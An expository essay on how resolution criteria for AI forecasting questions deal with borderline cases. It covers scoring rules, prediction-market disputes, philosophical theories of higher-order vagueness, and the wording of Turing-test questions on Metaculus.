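# Borderline cases in the resolution criteria of AI forecasting questions

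## Forecasting questions, their resolution criteria and borderline cases

A forecasting question is a question about the future, such as "Will an AI system score above 90 per cent on this benchmark before 2028?", on which people state probabilities or trade. It comes with rules for deciding its answer, called resolution criteria. The official decision on the answer is the question's resolution, and whoever issues it is the resolver. Depending on the platform, the resolver is the question's author, an administrator, an appointed panel or token holders who vote.

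Many questions about AI start from a term with no agreed meaning, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most mental work). Question writers therefore operationalize the term, meaning they replace it with conditions that can be checked.

### From text to score

On Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores forecasters in points, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators pick the better proposals and help to edit them. Forecasters can enter a probability and revise it as often as they like between the question's open and close dates. Meanwhile, the site displays a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Around the resolution date, an administrator compares events with the criteria and rules Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened. "Annulled",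 an option since April 2023, means that the facts are clear but it is unclear how the question applies to them. Forecasts aren't scored in either case, and annulment in the broad sense covers both.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* opens with a naive rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and rejects it because it is not "proper". A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the naive rule, someone who believes that an event is 80 per cent likely and reports the probability p has an expected score of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.2 + 0.6p. This is highest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock used in the forecasting tournaments of his Good Judgment Project,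 is proper. It penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so her expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is smallest at p = 0.8.

Metaculus gives an example of a five-day question on which Alex forecasts 80 per cent throughout and Cedar joins on the second day at 20 per cent. The question resolves Yes, and Alex finishes at +96 and Cedar at −106 on the score that compares forecasters with one another. The only information about the event that the formula uses is the administrator's ruling. If the administrator had ruled No, Cedar would have scored higher than Alex, and if the question had been annulled, neither would have received a score.

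On Manifold, a user writes a question, other users buy and sell shares in Yes and No with play money, and the question's author normally resolves the market by judgement. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post by a Manifold user, recommends resolving to a percentage, such as 75 per cent Yes, when the event partly happened. Metaculus does not offer this option for yes-or-no questions.

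Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money against each other rather than against a bookmaker. According to the law firm Steptoe, a contract there typically pays $1 if the event occurs and $0 if it does not. Reading the rules generously for one side therefore costs the other side money. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) formalizes these payouts using an outcome X that is either 0 or 1. A Yes share pays X and a No share pays 1 − X, so the pair always pays 1 and the two prices should add up to about 1. Under standard assumptions, the price of a Yes share approximates the probability that X will be 1.

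Whether X equals 1 depends on more than the question's headline. Gebele and Matthes also list the source that the resolver must consult, the cut-off time and the rules for exceptions. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket both run markets on the day's highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses the reading from Central Park and Polymarket uses the one from LaGuardia Airport. Contracts with the same headline can therefore resolve differently on the same day.

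### Why platforms operationalize

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because they fix in advance what forecasters are predicting and how they agree to be scored. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the same criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The aggregate forecast is also worse, because it combines answers to two different questions.

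Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to leave the resolver little discretion, define terms even if the definitions seem pedantic, spell out what happens in plausible edge cases, and include a fallback in case a data source disappears. Under the guidelines, an administrator should need no more than about 15 minutes to resolve a question, unless it is important.

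The ideal behind this advice comes from decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, described it in *Decision Analysis* (1988). He imagined a clairvoyant who knows the future and has access to every newspaper and instrument reading still to come. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred. In his later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity but has no judgment. His colleagues were already using the idea before 1988. The glossary of *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines a "clairvoyance test", which a quantity passes if a clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification.

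Metaculus recommends the same test to its question writers under Tetlock's name. It gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has difficulty passing. Someone who had watched every AI system for the next fifty years and read every log file would still need to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell one goal from another. Because the clairvoyant already knows all the facts, any remaining difficulty in answering the question comes from its wording.

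Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between the rigor needed to pass the test and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the Eurozone is stable, but a tournament can only ask about something like Spanish bond yields, which are weak evidence about the Eurozone as a whole. He proposes asking a cluster of small questions that together bear on the large one.

Clear criteria can also fail to capture what the question's author cared about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, and none came. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thinks it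 is not uncommon for a technicality to make a Metaculus question resolve against what most people see as a fairly clear answer.

### Borderline cases

A vague term is one with borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For example, noon is clearly day, as opposed to night, and midnight clearly is not, but at some moments in the evening neither answer seems right, and looking harder at the sky doesn't help. It is also unclear when those moments begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* uses this example to illustrate higher-order vagueness, which is unclarity about which cases are borderline. Twilight is borderline between day and night, and some times are borderline between day and twilight. Philosophers disagree about whether the series continues without end, and some reject even its first step.

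Suppose a town bans leaf blowers outside daytime and, to prevent arguments, defines day in the bylaw as the time between sunrise and sunset listed in a named almanac. Philosophers call this a precisification, which makes a vague term exact without changing its clear cases, such as noon and midnight. The almanac's times fit the ordinary meaning of "day" no better than a line drawn ten minutes later would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge a precisification by how simple, conservative and fruitful it is.

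Operationalizing a forecasting question is often the same operation, but not always. Under the missile question's criteria, a launch that actually took place counted as no launch, even though it was about as clear a case of a launch as there could be.

### Four things people confuse with vagueness

A question on whether an AI agent will run a shop "without significant human help" has a borderline case if the agent does most of the work and the staff step in about once a week. This is vagueness in the strict sense, because everyone may know exactly what the staff did and still not know whether the help was significant.

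Ambiguity is a matter of two or more distinct readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "child", which can mean anybody's offspring, of whatever age, or only a young one. An AI example is a question on whether a system will "win a gold medal" at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could require the organizers to hand over a medal or could require only a score at the level that earns one. The speaker has a power over ambiguity that she lacks over vagueness. She can say which of the two senses of "child" she meant. She cannot make the word literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, because that sharp concept was never among its senses. The same goes for authors of forecasting questions. An author who clears up an ambiguity reports what she had in mind all along, whereas one who draws a line through a blurred edge adds a rule, possibly after people have staked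 points or money on the old text. Metaculus does allow clarifications of open questions, chiefly when the question is new or when the added detail doesn't change its meaning much. (The site's "Ambiguous" ruling is a false friend here. It concerns unclear facts, not double meanings.)

Information is missing when a question has an answer but nobody resolving it knows the answer. For example, a developer might announce that an unreleased model passed a test named in the criteria, but publish neither the transcripts nor the score. A clairvoyant could still resolve the question, because they would know whether the model passed.

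It is easy to mistake missing information for vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the two by distinguishing relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" relative to a glance, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. Similarly, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, though many people would assume that the question has no answer. A resolver who annuls a forecasting question as hopelessly vague may not have looked for a way to settle it.

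Measurement error occurs when a reported number differs from the quantity it is supposed to capture. Suppose a question sets its threshold at 90 per cent on a benchmark, and one model scores 89.6 on Monday and 90.3 on Tuesday. The threshold is precise, but the wording still has to specify which score counts. Metaculus notes that some questions are about whatever a particular body publishes, while others are about the truth and use the publication as an acceptable approximation, and that in many cases nobody can tell which the author intended. In those cases, measurement error also makes the resolution ambiguous.

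In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the name "open texture" for the possibility that a term, however carefully defined, will meet a case nobody foresaw. Suppose an author writes a question on whether "a model" will prove a certain theorem, at a time when an AI system means one model. Several hundred cooperating copies of two companies' models then prove it together. The term may have had no troublesome cases when the question was written. Some accounts of vagueness are broad enough to include open texture. Charles Sanders Peirce, in a 1902 dictionary entry quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, counted a proposition as vague if the speaker's habits of language would have left it uncertain whether she meant to include some possible situations. In practice, open texture differs from other vagueness in when the troublesome cases appear. People tend not to develop criteria for cases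 they see no need to decide, and Metaculus concedes that even very well-crafted questions can't cover every possible outcome.

Open texture also exposes a practical weakness in the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant would see the unforeseen case, but a question writer running the test has to imagine future cases, so a question can pass the test and still fail years later if a case she did not imagine arises.

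Real disputes often mix several of these problems, as an example from outside AI shows. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's half-time show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. According to Steptoe, markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about whether she would "perform" had about $57 million in trading volume. Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi had tried to remove the vagueness beforehand with a rule that dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument did not count, so its outcome depended on whether she sang. Whether she made any sound is a matter of missing information. If she made a little sound under the music, it is vague whether that counted as singing under the rules. Kalshi invoked a clause that gives it discretion when the rules are ambiguous, and settled at the last traded price,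 paying 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share, instead of resolving the question as Yes or No.

Whether the same happens with forecasting questions about AI is partly a matter of logic and partly a matter of evidence. The issues are whether borderline cases return when someone applies the criteria and, if they do, whether the resolver finds an answer that the criteria had already fixed or makes one.

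Forecasts depend on how people expect borderline cases to be resolved, because a proper scoring rule rewards them for predicting the ruling. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that some AI system will clearly meet a question's criteria, a 10 per cent chance that every system will clearly fall short, and a 30 per cent chance that the best one will land in between. Without changing her opinion about AI, she should forecast 75 per cent if she expects the resolver to rule Yes on half of the in-between cases, and 60 per cent if she expects No on all of them. If she expects an annulment, those cases drop out of the scoring and she should forecast 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent.

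## Whether criteria can remove vagueness: the philosophical argument

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether an AI system will "reliably" pass a test before 2029. A system that passes 99 times in 100 clearly qualifies, one that passes 10 times clearly doesn't, and one that passes 80 times is a borderline case. If a system passes 90 times, it is hard to say whether it is a borderline case at all. Some readers would call it plainly reliable, others would call it borderline, and further facts about the system would not settle the disagreement.

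Philosophers describe such cases with an operator D, short for "definitely". Let R(n) mean that a system with n passes in 100 passes reliably, and let ¬ mean "not". Then DR(99) and D¬R(10) are both true. A sentence φ is borderline, written Bφ, when neither φ nor its negation is definite:

Bφ if and only if ¬Dφ and ¬D¬φ.

R(80) meets this condition. Since Bφ is itself a sentence, it can be borderline too, and in that case φ is a second-order borderline case:

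BBφ if and only if ¬DBφ and ¬D¬Bφ.

R(90) is the candidate here. Ninety passes are definitely not a definite failure, so the only doubt is whether they are a definite success. The condition therefore reduces to ¬DDR(90) and ¬D¬DR(90), meaning that it is not definite that 90 passes are definitely reliable, and not definite that they aren't definitely reliable. The iteration can continue to BBBφ and beyond. Everyone accepts that Dφ implies φ. Whether Dφ also implies DDφ is controversial, and several of the arguments below depend on the answer.

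### What a numerical rule leaves open

If the question's author replaces "reliably" with "in at least 90 of 100 trials", the cutoff becomes exact, since a system with 90 passes qualifies and one with 89 does not. But the criterion still contains the words "trial", "pass" and "system", which can have borderline cases of their own.

Suppose the system passes 89 runs and fails 10, and a server failure cuts off one more. If the interrupted run counts as a trial, the system has 89 passes in 100 and falls one short. If it doesn't, the tester may run the task again, and the system may get its ninetieth pass. It is also unclear whether a run counts as a pass if the task is to book a flight and the system books the right one but adds insurance that nobody asked for. And if the developer rewrites the system's instructions after the sixtieth run, whether the 100 trials tested one system or two depends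 on how much a system can change and still be the same one.

Some of these gaps are not vagueness. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Foster. Suppose we introduce the word "pearl" with two rules. Anything that has a certain chemical make-up and appearance and forms naturally inside an oyster is a pearl, and anything without that make-up and appearance is not. The rules leave artificial pearls undecided, because these have the required make-up and appearance but did not form naturally inside an oyster. Yet if we line up real pearls, then artificial ones, then plastic ones, the undecided cases start and stop at exact places.

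The lost run is like an artificial pearl, because the criteria happen not to mention server failures and one more sentence would settle the case. The rewritten instructions are more like the colors between red and orange. Correcting a typing error surely leaves the system the same, and swapping in a different company's model surely doesn't, but a long series of small changes connects the two, and nobody can say which change is the first doubtful one.

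Scott Soames, in *Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), nevertheless models vague words on partly defined ones. A partly defined word applies to some things, does not apply to others, and is undefined for the rest. Speakers have discretion over the undefined cases. If one speaker applies the word to such a case and the others go along, the word now covers that case, and everything sufficiently similar, in their conversation. On this model, a resolver who decides that the developer's new instructions left the system the same is using the discretion every speaker has, and also settles other small rewrites. Wright rejects the model for ordinary vague words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that speakers have no such discretion when they use a word literally.

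### Three claims about what comes back

People who say that criteria "reintroduce" vagueness may mean that the replacement terms are themselves vague, as "system" is in the example. This is ordinary, first-order vagueness in a different word, and it can be written with one B, as in "it is borderline whether the system after run 60 is the system before it." The criterion didn't reintroduce this vagueness. The only new vague term is "trial", since "system" and "pass" were already in the original question. Nobody had reason to notice them there because "reliably" was so much vaguer.

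A different claim is that the line between clear cases and those doubtful enough to annul or hand to a panel is itself vague. To annul a question for being unclear, a Metaculus administrator needs to tell unclear applications of it from clear ones. In a 1923 passage that Wright quotes, Bertrand Russell argued that we can't make language precise by forbidding the use of a word in its "penumbra", the region where its application is questionable, because "the penumbra itself is not accurately definable". An annulment rule is a prohibition of this kind. Michael Dummett made a similar point in 1959 about adding a word. If we call everything between a hill and a mountain an "eminence", some things will be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences.

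The philosopher Mark Sainsbury, quoted at length in Bobzien's *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (2013), counted the sets and boundaries that borderline cases create. A precise word divides things into two sets with one boundary. Allowing for borderline cases gives three sets and two boundaries, and allowing for borderline cases at each of those boundaries gives five sets and four boundaries. In general, a word that is vague to the nth order draws 2ⁿ boundaries between 2ⁿ + 1 sets. A forecasting question that can resolve only Yes or No has one boundary for people to dispute, and adding an annulment option gives it two.

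Finally, it can be vague which criteria can acceptably replace the original word. A precisification must preserve a word's clear cases. "At least 20 of 100" is therefore not a precisification of "reliably", because it would count clearly unreliable systems as reliable. "At least 91 of 100" excludes a system with 90 passes, which is acceptable if R(90) is borderline but not if R(90) is a clear case. We supposed that it is unclear which R(90) is, so it is also unclear whether 91 is an acceptable threshold, even though the threshold itself is exact.

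Only doubts about when to annul and which stand-ins are acceptable are higher-order vagueness in the strict sense, because both concern which cases of a term are clear. Each kind of doubt also affects a question differently. If "system" is vague, the question may have no fixed answer, and better drafting can help. If the grounds for annulment are vague, forecasters can't tell which doubtful outcomes will be left out of the scoring, and the forecaster who wavered between 60, 75 and 86 per cent at the end of the last section has no firm basis for choosing. Doubt about a stand-in for reliability doesn't affect the resolution, because the resolver can apply "at least 91" without an opinion about reliability. It does affect people who want to infer from the resolution whether AI systems have become reliable.

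For the purpose of resolving the question, a numerical threshold removes the vagueness of the word it replaces, so the thesis that criteria reintroduce vagueness is too simple. The threshold leaves the question's other words as vague as they were and may add a few vague words of its own. Any second-order doubt in the resolution comes from the option to annul or refer the question, which the threshold did not create.

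### The dispute over higher orders

Many philosophers take higher-order vagueness for granted, but others think it doesn't exist. If it doesn't, annulment and stand-ins need a different explanation from the one just given.

In a well-known argument published in 1985, Roy Sorensen concluded that the word "vague" is itself vague. *Vagueness, Truth and Varzi* (Hull, 2005) restates the argument. Let "n-small" mean "small or less than n". "1-small" is vague, since it has practically the same borderline cases as "small". If "n-small" is vague, "(n+1)-small" seems to be vague too, because raising the limit by one can hardly make a vague word precise. But "billion-small" is precise, because every number below a billion fits the definition and no number from a billion upward is even close to small. The terms stop being vague somewhere in the series, and nobody can say where, so "vague" must be vague,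 just as "small" is.

Dominic Hyde built on this in *Why higher-order vagueness is a pseudo-problem* (1994), concluding that higher-order vagueness is real but harmless. He reasoned that if a vague word is one with borderline cases, and "vague" is itself vague, then there are borderline cases of borderline cases, and the theory needs no addition to account for them. Michael Tye objected that this shows only that some vague words have borderline cases of borderline cases, and perhaps not that all do.

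Achille Varzi objects in *Higher-Order Vagueness and the Vagueness of ‘Vague’* (2003) that the argument is circular. "n-small" is vague as long as some borderline small number is n or larger, so it can be unclear whether "n-small" is vague only if it is unclear where the borderline small numbers end. Sorensen must therefore assume that "small" has borderline borderline cases, which is what Hyde wanted to prove. In *The Vagueness of ‘Vague’* (2005), Varzi still accepts that "vague" is vague, and he defends Sorensen against the objection that all the vagueness in the example belongs to "small". He objects only that nobody can use Sorensen's proof to convince someone who doubts that second-order cases exist. That seems right, and it means Hyde's argument depends on an assumption that a sceptic can reject.

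The sceptics' best-developed argument starts from the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. A system with 99 passes is reliable. One pass fewer surely can't turn a reliable system into an unreliable one, so a system with 98 is reliable too, and after 89 such steps a system with 10 passes is reliable. To block the argument we seem to need an exact count at which reliability ends. A popular way out is to deny only that definite reliability borders directly on definite unreliability:

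there is no n such that DR(n) and D¬R(n−1).

This is a gap principle. It requires some borderline cases in between and causes no paradox by itself. But the edge of the definite cases does not look sharp either, so the same reasoning calls for a second principle:

there is no n such that DDR(n) and D¬DR(n−1).

Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?*, argued that this second principle brings the paradox back. He used the rule that whatever follows from definite premises is definite, and he took the gap principle to be definite. A system with 10 passes is definitely not definitely reliable. If one with 11 passes were definitely reliable, then by the rule it would be definitely definitely reliable, and the two systems would form a pair that the gap principle forbids. So the system with 11 passes is not definitely reliable and, by the rule again, this is definite. Repeating the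 reasoning for 12, 13 and so on proves, after 89 rounds, that a system with 99 passes is not definitely reliable, although it was our example of a clear case.

A defender of higher orders can drop the rule and hold that a system may be definitely reliable without being definitely definitely so. Wright replied in 2010 with the operator "absolutely", where something is absolutely true if it stays true however many times we put "definitely" in front of it. Elia Zardini had pointed out to him that whatever is absolutely true is also absolutely absolutely true. The rule therefore can't fail in the same way for "absolutely", and the paradox returns. The defender's remaining option is to deny that even the best cases are absolute, but Wright finds it hard to deny that a man whose scalp looks perfectly smooth under any microscope is absolutely bald.

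Delia Graff Fara's *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) shows that a finite series can't have separate borderline cases for each of infinitely many orders of vagueness. Our series has only 101 possible counts, from 0 to 100. If there is no last order of vagueness, at least one count must be borderline at infinitely many orders. The orders then can't be separate zones, each narrower than the one before. Fara, who coined the term "gap principle", also argues that philosophers who treat borderline sentences as neither true nor false can't consistently accept every gap principle for a finite series.

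Dummett's remark about eminences seems obviously right, and Wright agrees that the new word would not produce a precise practice, but he explains the failure differently. Russell and Dummett gave no argument for their claim, which is partly a prediction about how people would use a word, and Wright thinks the natural response should be "How do you know?" He thinks people have trouble forming an opinion about a borderline case. They don't recognize it as a third kind of thing, as they recognize purple between red and blue, so they have no settled concept to guide them in applying "eminence". On this view, an administrator who must annul the borderline cases has an instruction without clear content, which is a different problem from having one with clear content but blurred boundaries.

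Wright also expects a new category to change how people apply the neighboring ones. A child who has learned only "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" will put reddish-purple bricks in the red box and bluish-purple ones in the blue box. If he then gets a purple box, he will move some of those bricks into it. If resolvers behave the same way, then once a platform introduces annulment, they should annul some questions that they would previously have resolved Yes or No without much hesitation.

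Diana Raffman's doubts about higher-order vagueness rest more on how people speak. Ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases, and she has some experimental support for the view that calling something borderline is always optional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason they avoid repeating "million", which is that the result is confusing, though meaningful. They add that anyone who fails to recognize borderline cases of "noonish" hasn't mastered the word, so calling something borderline can't always be optional. The experimental finding seems to me compatible with both positions, since a person who draws a sharp line may be exercising an option or making a mistake.

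Bobzien thinks the sceptics conflate two everyday uses of "borderline". In the first, someone sorting colored patches into a blue box and a green box finds a patch that is neither and fetches a third box for it. To use the third box, she has to be able to identify the patch as neither blue nor green. In the second, "it's borderline" means that she can't tell whether the patch is blue. She can't identify it as blue or as not blue, and for all she knows it could be either. The sorter can add a fourth and a fifth box between the existing ones without creating a paradox, because each patch is only ever in one box. In Bobzien's view, the paradoxes appear when philosophers combine the sorter's separate, recognizable categories with the inability to tell.

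Her own theory keeps only the inability to tell. According to Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, if it is borderline whether φ, it is also borderline whether it is borderline, and so on without end:

Bφ implies BBφ.

The same cases are then borderline at every order, so a finite series can contain them all, and Fara's observation is not a problem for this view. Bobzien also accepts that Dφ implies DDφ. The drawback is that there are no clear borderline cases. We can't establish that a system with 80 passes is a borderline case of reliability, although we began the example by saying that it was.

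If "borderline" means that one can't tell, an administrator can never establish that a case is borderline, so she can never establish that it meets the condition for annulment. If she annuls anyway, she is using a third category alongside Yes and No, and her inability to decide between those two does not by itself show that the case belongs in the third.

Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that Bobzien's theory is implausible and inconsistent, and that a paradox of higher-order vagueness needs fewer assumptions than earlier writers had used. He proposes to describe vagueness through what speakers do. Roughly, competent speakers need not agree on where a vague word applies, where it doesn't and where some other response is right. Stewart Shapiro had also appealed to competent speakers, holding that so-called second-order vagueness in "bald" is only ordinary vagueness in the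 phrase "competent speaker". Bobzien, in *In defense of true higher-order vagueness*, objects that "borderline borderline bald" should get its meaning from applying "borderline" twice, and that on Shapiro's account it doesn't.

Platforms can use Shapiro's idea whether or not it is a correct theory of English. For example, a platform might annul a question unless four of five named panelists give the same answer. The list of names replaces "competent speaker", and a vote count replaces the judgment that a case is doubtful, so the boundary of annulment is sharp. Wright also allows for this option, but he notes that such a verdict is about the people judging and no longer about the case. Five panelists may agree on a case that most readers find doubtful, or split over one that most readers find easy.

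The disagreement over higher-order vagueness matters little to question writers, because Wright and Dummett both expect that an instruction to treat borderline cases separately will not produce a precise practice, though only Dummett attributes this to further borderline cases. A platform that wants one has to give its resolvers something else to go by, such as a vote count.

### How much the regress argument proves

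According to the regress argument, criteria can never be free of vagueness. To remove the vagueness of a word, an author has to explain it in other words. Those words have borderline cases of their own, and explaining them takes still more words.

Not every expression is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the notation for checkers, programming languages and mathematical descriptions as small languages that have eliminated vagueness. A question's author can therefore name a published script and require it to print a number of at least 90. She will still need ordinary words to specify which system the script must test and who may run it, so some vagueness remains in those parts of the criteria.

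Even if every criterion contains a vague word, and therefore leaves some possible case unsettled, such a case may never occur. A forecasting question has to be resolved only once, on the basis of what actually happens, so a criterion is sharp enough to resolve it if what happens clearly meets or clearly fails that criterion.

The 90-in-100 rule leaves some doubtful cases, but it can leave far fewer than the word "reliably" does. Suppose that two of the 100 runs are disputed. The number of passes among the other 98 can be anything from 0 to 98. If it is 90 or more, the answer is Yes however the disputed runs are counted, and if it is 87 or fewer, the answer is No. Only 88 and 89 leave the answer open, which is 2 of 99 possible counts. If "reliably" is borderline for every count from 60 to 89, the original question was open for 30 of 101 possible counts.

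Counting possibilities in this way treats them as equally likely, which they usually aren't. Authors tend to choose thresholds that make a question hard to predict. If the best system scored 85 when the author wrote the question, a score close to 90 is one of the likelier results. Developers who know the threshold may also stop improving a system, or start publicizing it, as soon as it gets there. A rule that leaves only 2 per cent of the possible scores in doubt could therefore lead to a dispute much more than 2 per cent of the time.

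Further drafting reduces doubt only if the new words produce fewer borderline cases than the old ones. An author could define a trial as a run that ends when the system returns an answer or an hour has passed. That settles how to treat a system that never answers, but not one that returns half an answer after 59 minutes. The second case is probably rarer, so the definition is worth having. Kalshi's definition of "perform" in the Super Bowl market was less successful, because it only replaced doubt about what counts as performing with doubt about what counts as singing.

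## What the wording of Turing-test criteria leaves open

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that could be tested. But as Kurzweil (2002) points out in *A wager on the Turing test*, Turing never specified how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judges and the human participants should be. His criterion for passing was that the interrogator should go wrong as often as in a parlor game in which a man pretends to be a woman. People often say instead that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes, but according to *Who are you?* (2026), those figures come from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

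Anyone who uses a Turing test in a forecasting question has to fill these gaps or leave them to the resolver. Three Metaculus questions and a well-known bet fill them in different ways.

### The Loebner silver medal

Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, opened in January 2020. Metaculus later retitled it to ask about "weakly general" AI. The question requires a single system to meet conditions on a language benchmark, a school exam and a video game, and to "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver ...".

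The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest, launched in 1990, in which judges chatted with programs and people. The program that seemed most human won a bronze medal. The silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person. No program ever won it, so there is no silver-medal performance to compare a new system with.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post about this condition, describes the 2018 finals. Four judges faced four programs and four people over four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program won silver if it fooled half the judges. The post notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If every judge could only guess, the program would have an even chance of fooling each one, so it would fool at least two of the four with probability 11/16, or about 69 per cent. This makes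 "reliably" hard to apply. If a 69 per cent chance of winning doesn't count as reliable, a program would have to be judged human more often than the people it competes against.

The organizers also kept changing the rules. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to talk to a program and a person at the same time, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes. The last contest, in 2019, had no panel of judges and no human competitors. Members of the public chatted with the programs, knowing that they were programs. So when question 3479 opened a few months later, the most recent Loebner contest had not been a Turing test. The post's author assumes that the condition means the traditional format with judges, which is surely right, but that format includes both the five-minute and the 25-minute versions.

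Another question depended on the prize more directly. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), question 8025, opened on 24 September 2021, after the contest had ended. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 27 October, more than three years before it was due to close, probably because the contest no longer existed. Only five people had made a forecast. Metaculus had no "Annulled" option until 2023, so readers cannot tell from the label whether the administrator thought the facts were unclear or thought the question no longer applied to them.

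Question 8025 depended on whether a named contest had awarded a named medal, which is about as clear as a forecasting question can be. Howard's clairvoyant would have had no trouble with it. The problem was that "the Loebner Prize" no longer referred to a contest that could award anything. Unless somebody revived the contest, the answer was "never". The forecasting range allowed for that with an option for dates after 2100, but the answer was not worth forecasting.

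Question 3479 has a different problem. It refers to a type of test, and a test of that type could still be held after the contest that made it familiar has ended. The leaf-blower bylaw, which takes its sunset times from a named almanac, would have no times to use if the almanac closed down. A bylaw that relied on "an almanac of the type" could use another one, but somebody would have to decide which others were of that type. Similarly, now that the Loebner Prize has ended, its organizers can no longer settle the details by holding a contest and awarding or withholding the medal. The remaining uncertainty is partly ambiguity, which the question's author could resolve by saying which year's rules he had in mind. It is also partly vagueness, because he would still have to say how far a test may depart from those rules, for example with six judges or 20-minute rounds.

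Metaculus question 3479 can also resolve without a test, if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it is able to meet the conditions. "Confident" and "credible" are also vague. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts vote. At least one other Metaculus question has the same problem, because it asks how many years after the "silver" Turing test AGI will arrive, and its 41 forecasters can't be sure when the count begins.

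### Two hours, or something similar

Question 5121, which Metaculus opened in August 2020, describes the test instead of naming a contest. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The length is exact, but passing "one that is sufficiently similar" also counts, and the administrators must consider the test well designed.

The similarity clause makes a precise threshold vague. On its own, a two-hour minimum would exclude a test of 119 minutes and admit one of 120. With the clause, two hours becomes an example of an acceptable length. A 119-minute test presumably counts and a five-minute test presumably doesn't, but the criteria don't specify where between them the cutoff falls.

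The clause is useful because without it, a convincing test that fell a minute short would not count, much as North Korea's launch did not count without confirmation from the Department of Defense. But it also requires the resolver to weigh different kinds of shortfall against each other. A 90-minute test with expert judges falls short of the model test in length, while a three-hour test with careless judges falls short in the quality of its judging. To rank them, the resolver needs to know what the similarity has to be sufficient for. If it has to be sufficient for showing that the system is generally intelligent, she needs an opinion about general intelligence, which the criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

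### Half the judges and a fifth of the people

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), question 11861, is the most carefully defined of the three. Its author, Matthew Barnett, offered it as a clearer replacement for an earlier operationalization of AGI. It has no similarity clause, and it defines each adjective in its title.

A test counts as long only if the AI talks with judges for "at least two consecutive hours", which can mean two hours with each judge or two hours in all. If eight judges each question the AI for 15 minutes, one after another, the test is long enough only on the second reading. Barnett could remove this ambiguity by saying which he meant.

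A test is informed if all the judges and all the "human confederates" (the people competing with the AI) have an expert-level understanding of current AI and of how it fails. "Expert-level" is vague, and the vagueness matters more because every participant must qualify. Suppose a test has ten judges and ten confederates, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being someone whose expertise is debatable. The chance that at least one of the 20 is debatable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only most of the participants had to be experts, such cases would rarely affect whether the test qualified.

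A test is adversarial only if its judges and confederates try in good faith, to the best of their abilities, to make the AI lose. Readers often can't tell from a published report whether someone tried, because the report leaves out things a judge knows about her own effort. The criterion is also vague about how much effort counts as someone's best.

For the AI to pass, at least 50 per cent of the judges must rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human confederates. In Barnett's example there are five confederates, each 20 per cent of the total, so a judge counts in the AI's favor if she names one of them as her best guess for the impostor.

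The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on the number of confederates, which the criteria do not fix. Suppose judges cannot tell an AI from a person, so each judge ranks it and the n confederates in random order. The AI is then equally likely to rank above 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n of them. It has to rank above at least one, so its chance with each judge is 1/2 if there is one confederate and 5/6 if there are five. With ten independent judges, the same AI passes about 62 per cent of the time against one confederate and over 99 per cent against five.

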